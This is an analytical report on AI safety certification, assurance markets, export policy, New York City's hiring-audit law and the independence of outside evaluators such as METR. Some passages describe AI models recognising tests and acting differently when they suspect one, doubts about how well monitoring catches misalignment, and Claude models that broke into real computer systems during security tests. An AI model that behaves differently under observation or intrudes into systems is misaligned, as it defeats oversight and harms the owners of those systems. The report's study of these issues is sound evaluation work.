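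A language model can also treat the same application differently on a second try. Suppose a model judges 97 of 100 applications correctly on a single try. If it always fails on the same three, it will judge the other 97 correctly in all of five tries. If its mistakes are random, it will judge only about 86 correctly in all five.

If a certificate gave only the single-try figure, a buyer could not tell which of these two models it was getting. The Hamburg firm could partly check this by submitting the same applications five times, with small changes of wording, and seeing whether the same people came top.

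A second difficulty is that the product changes after the test. If the company updates its tool every three months and tests it once a year, customers use the tested version for only a quarter of the time. The developer of the rented model can also replace it, which changes the tool without any action by the company. Under the AI Act, a substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the seller planned and documented in its first assessment do not count as substantial. The seller of a hiring tool also makes the first judgement of whether a change is substantial. The European Commission plans to write guidelines on this question.

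Sewing machines also sew the same way whether or not an inspector is watching, but a language model can sometimes tell from the wording of a task that it is being tested. A model that suspects a test does not necessarily behave differently, but if it nearly always suspects one, the tester has few runs without suspicion to compare. If a model suspected a test in 950 of 1,000 runs, only the other 50 would show how it acts when it does not. Even if it behaved well in all 50, its rate of misbehaviour when unsuspecting could still be as high as about 6 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level.

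Cars have also behaved differently under test than in ordinary use. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen's diesel cars contained software that recognised the official emissions test and turned the pollution controls fully on only then. On the road, some emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides. Researchers in West Virginia had found the discrepancy by driving the cars with measuring equipment on board, and the EU later added road tests to its approval procedure. Volkswagen's engineers wrote their software to cheat, whereas an AI model can act differently under test without anyone intending it, but the remedy of measuring in ordinary use applies to both.

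Test awareness matters much less for a hiring tool. A job application in a test looks just like a real one, so a model has little basis for distinguishing them. Test awareness mainly undermines certificates about rare and dangerous conduct, which are the ones governments most want.

### The case for certifying the company

Defenders of ISO/IEC 42001 can argue that it makes sense to certify companies instead of products because AI systems change constantly. A test result for version 5 no longer applies when version 6 comes out, but a company that tests every version properly will also test version 6. Sending each update to an outside laboratory would be slow and expensive, and could delay safety fixes.

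The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) tried something close to this. In 2017 it picked nine companies, including Apple, Samsung and Roche, for a pilot in which it would vet software makers for their culture of quality and then review their products more lightly. It ended the pilot in 2022 after concluding that it would need new powers from Congress to run such a scheme. The pilot therefore never showed whether a well-run company reliably makes safe software.

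Since then the FDA has taken a middle course for medical devices that use AI. A maker can describe in advance the updates it plans, how it will test each one and what results each must achieve. If the agency approves the plan along with the device, the maker can release those updates without applying again. This keeps the speed of a process standard, but the plan sets pass marks for the product, which ISO/IEC 42001 does not require.

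American manufacturers made gains after ISO 9000 certification, which gives the defenders some support. But among sites certified to ISO 14001, only those that implemented the standard well did better than uncertified ones, so the defenders' case would depend heavily on whether AI auditors can tell good implementation from bad.

Nobody appears to have compared companies certified to ISO/IEC 42001 with similar uncertified ones on outcomes for their users, such as wrong rejections or security breaches. The matching method that economists used for ISO 9000 would work here, but it needs a register of certificate holders, a public record of AI incidents, and a few years of data from both.

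## Whether foreign buyers and governments reward proof of AI safety

Certificates can raise exports without proving much about quality, as ISO 9000 may have done in China. So a government that hopes to sell AI abroad needs to know whether foreign buyers pay more for AI that comes with proof of safety, or reject AI that comes without it. This is a separate question from how much an ISO/IEC 42001 audit proves.

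### The case that safety sells

Nguyen expects both, and he thinks the extra money will come from requirements that a buyer can't easily waive, such as procurement rules, insurers' terms and directors' fear of lawsuits. He also thinks AI purchases over the next three years will tie buyers to their suppliers for a generation, so the first country with trusted checks will keep its lead.

On this argument, Chinese firms can't do the same because Beijing's approval counts for little abroad. An official buying software for a European hospital, for example, can't justify the purchase with a certificate the ministry doesn't recognise. Nguyen expects the market to split, with Chinese AI selling where price matters most and regulators are weak, and independently checked AI selling at higher prices in healthcare, finance and infrastructure.

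Nguyen gives no prices for either kind. His most recent evidence is OpenClaw, an open-source agent that manages people's email and calendars. It spread quickly in January 2026, and within days researchers had found more than 230 malicious add-ons and ways to hijack the agent. Nguyen reports that businesses have since banned it. The bans show that companies will drop a product once it has proved dangerous, but they are weak evidence that companies would have paid extra beforehand for a rival that had been checked, especially since many people installed OpenClaw without any checks.

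The EU's version of the argument depends more on politics. In its resolution of 20 May, *Opportunities and challenges presented by a comprehensive artificial intelligence strategy* (2026), the European Parliament said that EU rules on data and AI "can become a competitive advantage" in markets that value transparency and rights, provided that the EU promotes them internationally. This argument again relies on the California effect. Every seller in the EU must follow the AI Act, so the Act gives European firms no edge at home. They gain one only if another country, such as Brazil or Japan, adopts similar rules that European firms already meet. Members of the Parliament also warned that diverging AI rules could split markets and raise trade costs, which is likely if other governments write their own.

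Singapore is trying to make it cheaper for its companies to prove their AI is safe. Its home market has about six million people, so an ambitious AI company there has to satisfy foreign buyers early. The government offers free testing software and maps its own framework onto foreign ones, which lets a company reuse the same evidence. If this works, Singaporean companies will spend less on proof than their rivals, and they will gain even if no buyer pays a premium for it.

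Some of the people who claim that foreign buyers and governments reward proof of AI safety also sell that proof. techUK, the trade association for British technology firms, sees "a real opportunity" for the country in assurance in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*, and the companies it brings together include makers of assurance tools. Certifiers and consultants earn their fees whether or not a client's exports rise, so their enthusiasm isn't evidence that certification helps exports, though they may be right.

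### Selling the checks themselves

Britain's argument, by contrast, is about exporting AI assurance, which a country can do successfully even if its own AI sells badly. Suppose a British auditor examines the Singapore company's hiring tool, and the company then wins the Hamburg contract. Britain has exported an audit and Singapore has exported software, possibly beating a British rival to the contract.

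*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), a study by Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), estimated that 524 firms supplied AI assurance in Britain, employed about 12,600 people and added £1.01 billion to the economy. It estimated that the market could pass £6.53 billion by 2035. Ten months later, DSIT's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) put the possible figure for 2035 at £18.8 billion, if barriers to using AI come down. From £1.01 billion in 2024, the lower forecast implies growth of about 18 per cent a year for eleven years, and the higher one about 30 per cent.

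Both forecasts cover the whole market, so they don't show how much of it would be exports. Many firms in the industry are also not independent checkers. Only 84 of the 524 specialise in assurance, while 225 are AI developers. Members of the public told DSIT's researchers that they would not trust assurance only from a profit-seeking developer.

DSIT expects accreditation to open foreign markets to British assurance firms because it is based on international standards. But Blind and colleagues, who studied ISO 9000, found that membership of the accreditors' arrangement clearly raised trade only among less developed countries, and most of the customers Britain hopes to win are outside that group. In September 2025, DSIT found that no body accredited by UKAS, Britain's national accreditor, was issuing certificates of competence in AI assurance. UKAS was still piloting accreditation for certifiers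 who audit against ISO/IEC 42001.

The department decided to start with the people who check AI products. It left certification of the products out of its plan and set up a consortium to turn assurance into a profession, with a code of ethics and a list of required skills. BCS, the professional body for computing, chairs the consortium, according to techUK's *One year on* (2026). The consortium may raise the quality of British auditors, but it does not give foreign buyers a British certificate to look for.

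The EU, the nearest large market, offers British certifiers less work than it might seem to. Under the AI Act, most sellers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance, so they don't legally need an outside auditor. British certifiers also lost the right to act as notified bodies when Britain left the single market. Those still working in the EU do so through subsidiaries there, as BSI does from the Netherlands.

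### An entry ticket or a higher price

A certificate may let a seller charge more, or it may only let the seller compete. Advocates of assurance tend not to distinguish between these two rewards.

Suppose a city wants a hiring tool, and ten equally good firms bid for a contract that would bring the winner a profit of €100,000. Each has a one in ten chance of winning, worth €10,000 on average. Then the city decides to accept only certified bidders, and four of the ten have certificates. Their chances rise to one in four, worth €25,000. Each certified firm gains €15,000 per tender on average, so three such tenders cover the cost of a €45,000 certificate, even though the price of the tool stays the same. Once the other six firms get certified, everyone's chances fall back to one in ten, and all ten have paid €45,000.

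Corbett and colleagues inferred something similar about ISO 9000 in America, where certified firms mostly held their position while others declined. A country's gain lasts only while its firms can get the certificate sooner or more cheaply than foreign firms. Nguyen's argument therefore depends on his deadline. If American, European and Chinese firms can all get the same certificate within a year or two, the certificate gives none of those countries an advantage.

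Some procurement rules already exclude sellers that lack a required certificate or registration. Since 2014 the British government has required suppliers that handle certain personal or sensitive information to hold Cyber Essentials, a basic computer security certificate. The AI Act will bar public employers from using high-risk hiring tools that are not registered in the EU database. Foreign and European sellers can both register, so the rule favours neither.

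In 2024 DSIT hoped to make an AI questionnaire, AI Management Essentials, part of British government purchasing. It draws on ISO/IEC 42001, the AI Act and the risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Sellers fill it in themselves, and a careless one could do so in an afternoon, but it would give officials more information than they have now.

None of the advocates compares the price of certified AI with that of similar uncertified AI. A fair comparison is hard because a company that can afford an audit usually also has better support staff and a better-known name. Sales lost for lack of a certificate are even harder to count. Buyers who reject a seller at the first stage rarely explain why, and the seller has an incentive to blame a missing certificate instead of a poor product.

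### What buyers know, and what insurers charge

Surveys are the next best evidence. DSIT's researchers surveyed 1,347 business leaders in seven industries online, interviewed 30 more at length and ran focus groups with 35 members of the public. Of the business leaders, 98 per cent were familiar with risk assessments, 61 per cent with conformity assessments and 35 per cent with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its flaws. Only 44 per cent felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI complied with existing British rules.

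The department found that most firms that buy assurance do so to protect their reputations. Its researchers concluded that consumers' purchases give businesses no clear signal about which risks are worth reducing, because people in the focus groups judged technology by shortcuts such as a familiar brand, word of mouth or a kitemark, the British mark for tested goods.

An AI mark could work as one of those shortcuts, but a familiar brand works as one too, which helps companies that are already famous. These findings also describe what people know and say, not what they buy, and few of them could have bought a certified AI product in 2024.

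Defence buyers are better informed and have more at stake, yet Knack, Shute and Ashurst (2026) conclude in *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* that the supply of assurance and the demand for it are both limited there as well. According to techUK, defence buyers who want outside testers lack skilled staff of their own or want to check a supplier's claims. In these cases the buyer orders the test, which avoids the conflict of interest that spoiled the audits in Gujarat, but the seller gets nothing it can show to a customer in another country.

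Insurers could reward proof of safety without any new law. If uncertified hiring tools cost an insurer €20,000 a year each in claims and certified ones €12,000, it could take up to €8,000 off the premium for a certified tool. To set that discount, it would first have to learn both figures. Nguyen himself points out that the United States has no federal system for tracking AI failures across industries. Independent researchers keep the AI Incident Database, which recorded a little over 360 incidents in 2025, but it doesn't include the systems that worked.

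If 2 per cent of uncertified tools and 1 per cent of certified ones led to a claim in a given year, an insurer would need about 2,300 policies of each kind to have a four in five chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level. Without such data, it can still sell insurance, but it has to assess each system itself or guess. Munich Re, a large German insurer, has covered the performance of AI models since 2018 and does its own assessments.

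Other insurers have pulled back from covering AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to exclude generative AI from general liability cover using standard wording from Verisk, which drafts policy forms for the industry. A safety certificate does not help a company whose policy has this exclusion.

### Famous firms and unknown ones

The first condition for a certificate to be worth its cost is that buyers can't judge quality for themselves. Buyers can judge a good deal about the leading AI models. The Hamburg firm can try one today for a few euros, compare its scores on dozens of independent tests and ask other customers. It also already knows that Google is a serious company.

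The company in Singapore, by contrast, is one of thousands of small firms that now sell AI tools for hiring, accounting or reading X-rays. Most foreign buyers have never heard of them, so they resemble the unknown suppliers that ISO 9000 seems to have helped most. If AI certificates raise exports, these firms are the most likely to benefit.

So far, proof of AI safety has mostly gone to the firms that need it least. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were among the first well-known holders of ISO/IEC 42001 certificates, and government institutes test the most capable models from the most famous developers. The institutes have good reason to choose those models, which could do the most damage. But famous firms gain less commercially from such proof than unknown ones do, just as Japan's inspections would have helped its exports less if they had covered only Nikon.

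Even with a famous model, a buyer's trial shows everyday quality well, rare failures badly and harm to other people not at all. If the model would help a stranger attack a power station, a Hamburg firm that uses it to sort job applications loses nothing, and it has no commercial reason to pay extra for a model from a developer that prevents such misuse. Similarly, customers who bought cloth from Gujarat had no reason to pay more to a factory that kept the river clean.

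This limits how far Nguyen's argument applies. Buyers may pay for proof that a tool won't embarrass them, leak their data or get them sued, but a government usually has to require proof that a model is safe for everyone else as a condition of sale.

### What is on the American menu

If trust is America's advantage, the government's sales effort should reflect it. The American AI Exports Program offers foreign buyers a choice of complete packages, each from a group of companies. The Commerce Department now calls it the American SI Exports Program, short for "super intelligence".

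The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a package to cover five layers: hardware and cloud services, data, models, security, and applications for particular jobs. Most of the detailed requirements concern nationality.

- At least 51 per cent of the value of the hardware should be American.
- American persons or firms must own and control at least 51 per cent of the company that owns the model, with some flexibility for open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.
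- No package may include an open-weight model from a "country of concern", a legal category that includes China.
- A foreign company may lead on hardware or models only in exceptional cases, and only in packages for its own country.

Officials then weigh compliance with the programme's rules, the goals of the president's executive order, national security, and cybersecurity. For cybersecurity, the call lists two sets of American guidelines from NIST and accepts comparable ones that suit the target market. Applicants describe the measures they will take. None of the four criteria covers how a model behaves, and applicants don't need an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate or a report from a government testing institute.

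Cybersecurity is part of safety, and a foreign ministry would be right to care about it. The phrase about comparable guidelines also allows a group of companies to offer whatever certificate a particular buyer wants. But companies do not need assurance in Nguyen's sense, independent and public, to be selected. When Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, called the United States "the global leader in trusted SI", the selection rules behind the phrase were mostly about ownership.

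The International Trade Administration reported that the programme received 78 applications by its June deadline. The Commerce Department named the first 33 successful groups on 16 November, according to *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026). They get help from American diplomats, faster reviews of export licences and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, which opened on 30 November, lets companies apply for single deals without offering all five layers.

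Critics doubt that the programme will cause many sales. *It's Not Too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* (Winter-Levy and Tawil, 2026) warns against using it to approve deals that industry would pursue anyway. *What the American AI Exports Program Means for Europe* (2026), from the Berlin think tank GPPi, adds that American companies' existing sales channels seem to work well, and that officials choose the winners without clear scoring. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so a new foreign contract next year would be weak evidence that the programme caused the sale.

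### Access by passport

Governments also decide which AI and which chips may cross their borders, and proof of safety has played little part in the recent decisions.

Singapore has done more than most countries to develop tests for AI, but since 19 November exporters have needed a licence to send advanced American chips there, as well as to Indonesia, Malaysia, Thailand and Brazil. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) attributes the requirement to a higher than normal risk that the chips will be diverted to other countries. Singapore's AI Verify tests how a model treats people, so it can't show where a chip will end up. The rule exempts companies with headquarters in the United States if they report on their chips. It also restricts exports to overseas data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies based in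 China and other countries under American arms embargoes.

Days later the Commerce Department (2026) announced an agreement with Qatar's government that allows exports of advanced American chips worth tens of billions of dollars.

Safety did affect one government decision, but it counted against the exporter. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) reports that on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The models returned on 1 July, so any business that had built on them had to manage without them for nineteen days. Anthropic had held an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate since January 2025, but it covers a company's procedures, and officials deciding on export controls care about what a model can do and who can access it.

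The episode adds a risk for foreign buyers that no safety certificate covers, because a government can cut off the supply of a model made in its country even if the model is reliable, fair and well tested. GPPi reports that European governments have become more anxious to reduce their dependence on foreign technology since the exports programme began, and American officials have openly criticised some of them for it.

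The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic supports the same conclusion, though the buyer is domestic. Anthropic had sought assurances that the military would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (October 2026).

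On 25 September an appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (November 2026) that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. In August a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation unconstitutionally punished the company for its speech.

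Anthropic's quarrel with the government was about who controls the use of a model after the sale, so it does not show that caution cost the company a customer. Better proof of safety would not have settled the quarrel. The government also has not consistently treated Anthropic as a danger. Stan mentions reports that it plans to name the company a national champion, along with Nvidia and OpenAI.

Importing governments have behaved in much the same way. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from government devices in February 2025 on security grounds. Seven months later, the American institute published its finding that agents built on a DeepSeek model were easier to hijack.

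### Cheap models from China

The spread of Chinese open-weight models most directly challenges the idea that buyers reward proof of safety. Companies around the world have adopted these models, and several of the models now perform close to the best American ones, according to GPPi. AI researcher Sebastian Raschka, in "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?" (December 2026), put the best of them about three months behind the best closed models.

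In 2025 AI Singapore, a government-funded programme, built a version of its language model for Southeast Asia on Qwen, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. Singapore, which wrote AI Verify, had no objection in principle to a Chinese model. Anyone can download, test and adjust Qwen, which may be worth more to a capable buyer than a certificate.

Nguyen can answer that he expected this, since he predicts that Chinese AI will succeed where price matters most. If he is right, Chinese models should stay out of hospitals, banks and public services in rich countries. Open weights make that exclusion hard to check or enforce. A German firm can download a Chinese model, run it on its own servers and build a hiring tool around it. As the tool's seller under the AI Act, it applies the CE mark. The buyer deals with a German company, so nobody needs to recognise a Chinese certificate.

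Nguyen is probably right that Chinese state approval isn't accepted abroad, but this may matter less than he thinks. A government that wants to keep Chinese models out has to exclude them by name, as the American exports programme does. The United States tried this before with Chinese equipment for 5G networks, and GPPi describes the results as mixed.

### Whether a certificate travels

A certificate is worth most to the small Singaporean seller if every country accepts it. Governments can cooperate on this to different degrees, and on AI they have concentrated on the easier forms of cooperation.

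| What governments share | What it saves an exporter | Example for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Definitions | Working out what foreign rules mean | Britain's planned terminology tool |
| A map between two sets of requirements | Writing the same procedures twice | Singapore's map from AI Verify to ISO/IEC 42001 |
| Test methods | Disputes over how to measure | Joint tests by government AI institutes |
| Certifiers | Paying for a second outside check | Possible under the AI Act, if the EU signs an agreement with the certifier's country |

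Even definitions are an obstacle. In DSIT's survey, 43 per cent of firms felt they had a limited understanding of both Britain's approach to regulating AI and other countries'. British officials say "AI assurance" where their American counterparts say "AI risk management", and the department thinks such differences restrict trade in assurance. In 2024 it was developing a tool to explain the different terms, and had begun work with NIST and Britain's National Physical Laboratory. The European Parliament wants future digital trade agreements to include cooperation between regulators on AI, so that each side understands the other's approach. This understanding would help exporters, but they would still have to be tested again abroad.

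The EU could go further by signing agreements that let foreign certifiers do the work of notified bodies, which the AI Act allows. But only a small share of AI systems need a notified body, so such an agreement would help makers of face-recognition systems and medical devices more than sellers of hiring tools, who can already apply the CE mark without an outside check.

ISO/IEC 42001 avoids part of this problem because, like ISO 9001, it has the same text worldwide. Buyers can ignore it, so it will probably matter most where they are already used to asking for certification.

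Governments can also limit which countries' providers benefit from certification. The European Parliament has asked the Commission to favour EU-based providers when public bodies buy critical cloud and AI services, while keeping access open to "like-minded" providers that meet EU certification requirements. A certificate would then help a Canadian company but not a Chinese one with identical results. Chen and Mattoo found that earlier agreements with such limits took trade away from countries outside them, especially developing ones.

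### Testing for caste bias in seven languages

Developing countries have the most to gain from cheap, portable proof of safety because their companies are the least known abroad, but these countries are also the least able to produce it. *Closing the AI Assurance Divide*, a brief by Dias for the non-profit Partnership on AI, draws on interviews with 20 practitioners in Africa, Latin America and Asia. One said that the firms carrying out AI assurance there are mainly those with international clients, and that they do it because of rules in rich countries, such as the AI Act. One interviewee's remark is weak evidence, but it fits the view that buyers' rules create the demand more than any price premium does.

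Tests borrowed from another country often miss local concerns. A widely used set of questions for detecting bias covers race, religion, disability and several other traits, but not caste. An employer in Mumbai who buys an American hiring tool with a clean report from this test would therefore learn little about how it treats lower-caste applicants. Researchers made a version for India, but before running their first experiment they had to check every question template by hand, rewrite or replace the unsuitable ones, and have human annotators confirm that the templates made sense in India. They also translated the templates into seven Indian languages, had people check the translations, and devised new ways of scoring the answers.

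Computing costs are a smaller obstacle than paying and keeping skilled people. A large American evaluation that Dias cites tested 30 models in 42 scenarios for about $38,000 in access fees, plus 19,500 hours on specialised chips, and checking a single model would cost a fraction of that. Dias reports that certification bodies in many developing countries lack the money and staff to take on AI, that few people there yet understand ISO/IEC 42001 well, and that many trained specialists emigrate. The initial budgets for AI safety work were about $2 million in India and $7 million in Brazil, compared with $82 million in the United States and $65 million in Britain.

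Privacy law can add to the expense. AICE Africa, a Kenyan research group, could not simply collect anonymous data from several countries to assess an AI system because of rules on where personal data may go. It had to use costly methods that leave the data on local devices.

A company in Nairobi that wants to sell to Hamburg may therefore have to hire a European or American certifier at European or American prices. The ISO 9000 estimates suggest that countries with few certificates, such as Bangladesh, lose sales as certification spreads among their customers. Certificates also did more for trade among less developed countries when the exporter's accreditor had joined the international arrangement. That makes a credible local accreditor a better investment than a national AI mark that foreigners have never heard of.

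Developing countries are also large buyers. India and Brazil have the most ChatGPT users after the United States. Surveys that Dias cites find high trust in AI in Malaysia, Vietnam, Thailand and Indonesia, and often too much reliance on it. Sellers have little reason to pay for proof of safety where customers already trust them, so someone else, most likely the government, would have to demand it.

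Governments in smaller economies may hesitate to impose rules like those in the EU's AI Act. The Act's duties on foreign companies drew threats of tariffs against the EU, which can respond by restricting access to its market of about 450 million people. Dias expects smaller economies with similar rules to face similar pressure, but most have no comparable market to withhold, and some depend on foreign aid.

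## Signs of box-ticking and looser rules in AI assurance

A government that requires proof of AI safety still depends on checkers who are willing to fail a paying client. Many of Gujarat's auditors were unwilling to, and TÜV Rheinland never looked closely enough at PIP to have to decide whether to fail it. It is harder to tell whether AI certifiers lose anything by passing a bad system, because most of their certificates are less than two years old and few have had time to be proved wrong.

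### Who picks the checker

| Checker | Who picks it | Who pays | What it can see | What it risks by passing a bad system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 certifier | The company | The company | Procedures and records | Its accreditation, if it has one |
| Bias auditor in New York City | The employer or the tool's maker | The same | Mostly figures from the client | Its good name |
| EU notified body for AI | The maker | The maker | The technical file, the data and, if necessary, the model | Its notification, and lawsuits |
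| METR, a non-profit, at Anthropic | Anthropic | Mainly METR's donors | Much of what employees see | Its good name |
| Government testing institute | The government, usually with the developer's consent | Taxpayers | Models, sometimes before release | Public embarrassment |

Clients choose and pay their certifiers, bias auditors and notified bodies, as audited firms did in Gujarat before the experiment. Evaluators of the most capable models work under newer arrangements. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), there is no settled way to fund these evaluators and no standard for what they may see.

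The consultancy Accenture and the AI company Anthropic each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in evaluators who work inside AI companies. But Accenture also earns money by helping businesses use AI, and in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic and plans to train about 30,000 of its staff on Claude. American rules would bar an accounting firm from auditing the books of a company with which it had that kind of tie.

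Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) sets out the company's own test of independence, under which evaluators should not hold shares in Anthropic or depend on it. Accenture has revenue of around $70 billion a year, so it can hardly depend on Anthropic, but it still has good reason to stay on friendly terms.

### New York lets employers decide whether the law applies

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since 5 July 2023, is the best-studied audit requirement for AI. It is one of the first laws in the world to require an independent bias audit of an algorithm, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. Employers may use an automated tool to screen candidates only if an independent auditor has audited it for bias within the past year. They must also publish information about the audit and tell candidates about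 the tool.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio", the share of a group that the tool selects divided by the share it selects of the most favoured group. If a tool shortlists 20 per cent of men and 16 per cent of women, the ratio for women is 0.8. American regulators have long treated a ratio below four fifths as a warning sign, but Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer whose tool scores 0.5 can publish the figure and keep using the tool, unless somebody sues under discrimination law.

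The city's rules let an employer rely on an audit that pools several employers' data, if it contributed its own data. For example, two employers might use the same tool, each with 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. At the first, the tool shortlists 30 per cent of men and 18 per cent of women, a ratio of 0.6. At the second, it shortlists 20 per cent of men and 24 per cent of women. In the pooled data, it shortlists 25 per cent of men and 21 per cent of women, and the first employer can publish the resulting ratio of 0.84.

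The rules leave much else to the auditor, including how to get access to the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). An audit can consist mostly of arithmetic on the client's figures. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) describe software that their auditing firm built to streamline compliance, and they list data reliability among the problems they met. A program that computes the ratio in seconds can't detect whether the client left out some of the applicants.

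Employers can avoid the audit altogether, which is simpler than choosing a lenient auditor. The city's rules cover a tool only if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule a human judgement. An employer can tell its recruiters to treat the score as one factor among several and conclude, without having to tell anyone, that the law does not apply. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) calls this discretion "unfettered" and cites a count of only nineteen published audits in the law's first six months.

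In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), 155 students looked for the required documents from 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices to candidates. Fewer than one employer in twenty had therefore published an audit, but the others did not necessarily break the law. Some used no tool of the kind it covers, and others had decided that theirs fell outside it. Some were probably ignoring the law, but an outsider can't tell which employers belong to which group.

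Nearly all the published audits reported ratios above 0.8. That could mean most hiring tools are fair, or that employers with bad results decided the law did not cover them. Buyers can normally treat a seller's failure to publish a result as a bad sign, since a seller with a good result would publish it. In New York, so many employers publish no audit that a jobseeker can learn nothing from a missing one.

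The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection enforces the law. Employers, not auditors, pay the fines, which start at $500 and reach $1,500 for repeat violations, with each day counted separately. New York State's comptroller, Thomas DiNapoli, reviewed the department's enforcement and in December 2025 judged it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

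The comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies that the department had already reviewed and found 17 possible violations, while the department had found one, according to RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). A comptroller's newsletter reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025) adds that the department had most trouble where employers did not disclose that they used AI. *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, by Timko and Schmidt, lists further faults, including inconsistent handling of complaints, little enforcement on the department's own initiative and weak reviews of the bias audits. The department accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations.

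New York's scheme failed mainly before any audit began. There is little evidence on whether bias auditors pass bad tools, because nobody has repeated their work the way engineers rechecked auditors' work in Gujarat.

### Have certifiers issued AI certificates without checking?

In 2025 and 2026, no court or regulator seems to have found that a certifier issued an AI certificate without doing the checks. This is only mildly reassuring, since nobody retests certified AI companies at random.

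*UK cybersecurity managers question speed-focused certification programs* (SC Media, 2026) reports a survey from a neighbouring field, in which 87 per cent of British cybersecurity managers doubted certification programmes that put speed first. About a fifth thought that certificates could go out of date soon after the audit. These are opinions, and they were collected by IO, which sells compliance software and competes with the fast programmes.

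Confirmed cases of box-ticking exist in accounting, where a regulator reads the auditors' files. In May 2024 the US Securities and Exchange Commission barred the accounting firm BF Borgers from working for listed companies and fined the firm and its owner $14 million. More than 1,500 official filings had included its deficient audits and reviews. Staff had copied working papers from earlier audits and changed the dates, much as consultants in China did with ISO 9001 manuals. If an AI auditor did the same, probably no one would notice.

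### A reviewer that found fault

METR evaluates the most capable AI models, and its reviews of Anthropic show that an outside reviewer can criticize a company even when working on its terms. In August 2026 Anthropic published a report arguing that catastrophic harm from misaligned models, which pursue aims their developers did not intend, was unlikely. The contents list of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) includes Claude's review of the assessment. Claude is the family of models being assessed, so the assessment also needed an outside review.

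METR published its own in October. For *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR's conclusions did not change during Anthropic's pre-publication checks.

The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to Anthropic's safeguards or training. They judged the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

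This was the second time that year that METR had accepted Anthropic's conclusion but rejected its argument. In May, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier report on whether models could automate research and development. Anthropic had relied on a staff survey and counted a missing answer as a "no". METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion on that evidence alone, but its own tests supported it. A pass-only certificate would have recorded a pass both times and left out METR's objections to the arguments, which were the most useful part of its reviews.

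Anthropic now gives a METR team access similar to an employee's and can't veto what the team publishes, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026). It can still require the team to redact some sensitive material, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) notes.

Closer access has let evaluators see evidence that they cannot publish. In November, METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Anthropic's July models had been low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Its companion study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but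 according to the study, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that had mattered most to those conclusions because it could help other developers move faster. METR listed the kinds of evidence it could not discuss, but readers have to trust its interpretation of that evidence.

Critics doubt that METR is independent enough to deserve this trust. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic can't take away. He quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a building with some of them. METR has also been open about the compromises behind its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which it contested few of the companies' redactions.

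Outside review can still turn up things a company misses. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. The models had been told that the tests were simulations, but an error had left them connected to the internet. Anthropic found these cases by scanning about 141,000 transcripts. Staff discovered a fourth in August when they were gathering transcripts that METR had requested and noticed some that the scan had missed, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

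METR's candour is evidence that competent people can find faults in an AI company's safety case, but it is much weaker evidence that they would go on reporting them if the company's sales depended on the result. No customer or regulator requires METR's approval, so Anthropic could still have sold its models if METR had judged the risk to be high, and it had little to gain by pressing METR for a better verdict. When a product can't be sold without a certificate, a refusal costs the client money, and the client has a strong reason to look for a more accommodating certifier.

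### What Europe postponed, and why

Certifiers can be lenient even when rules are strict, and governments can loosen the rules. The clearest case of loosening is the EU's decision to delay the AI Act's high-risk rules by 16 months for tools such as hiring software and by a year for AI inside products. The official reasons were late standards and slow preparation by member states.

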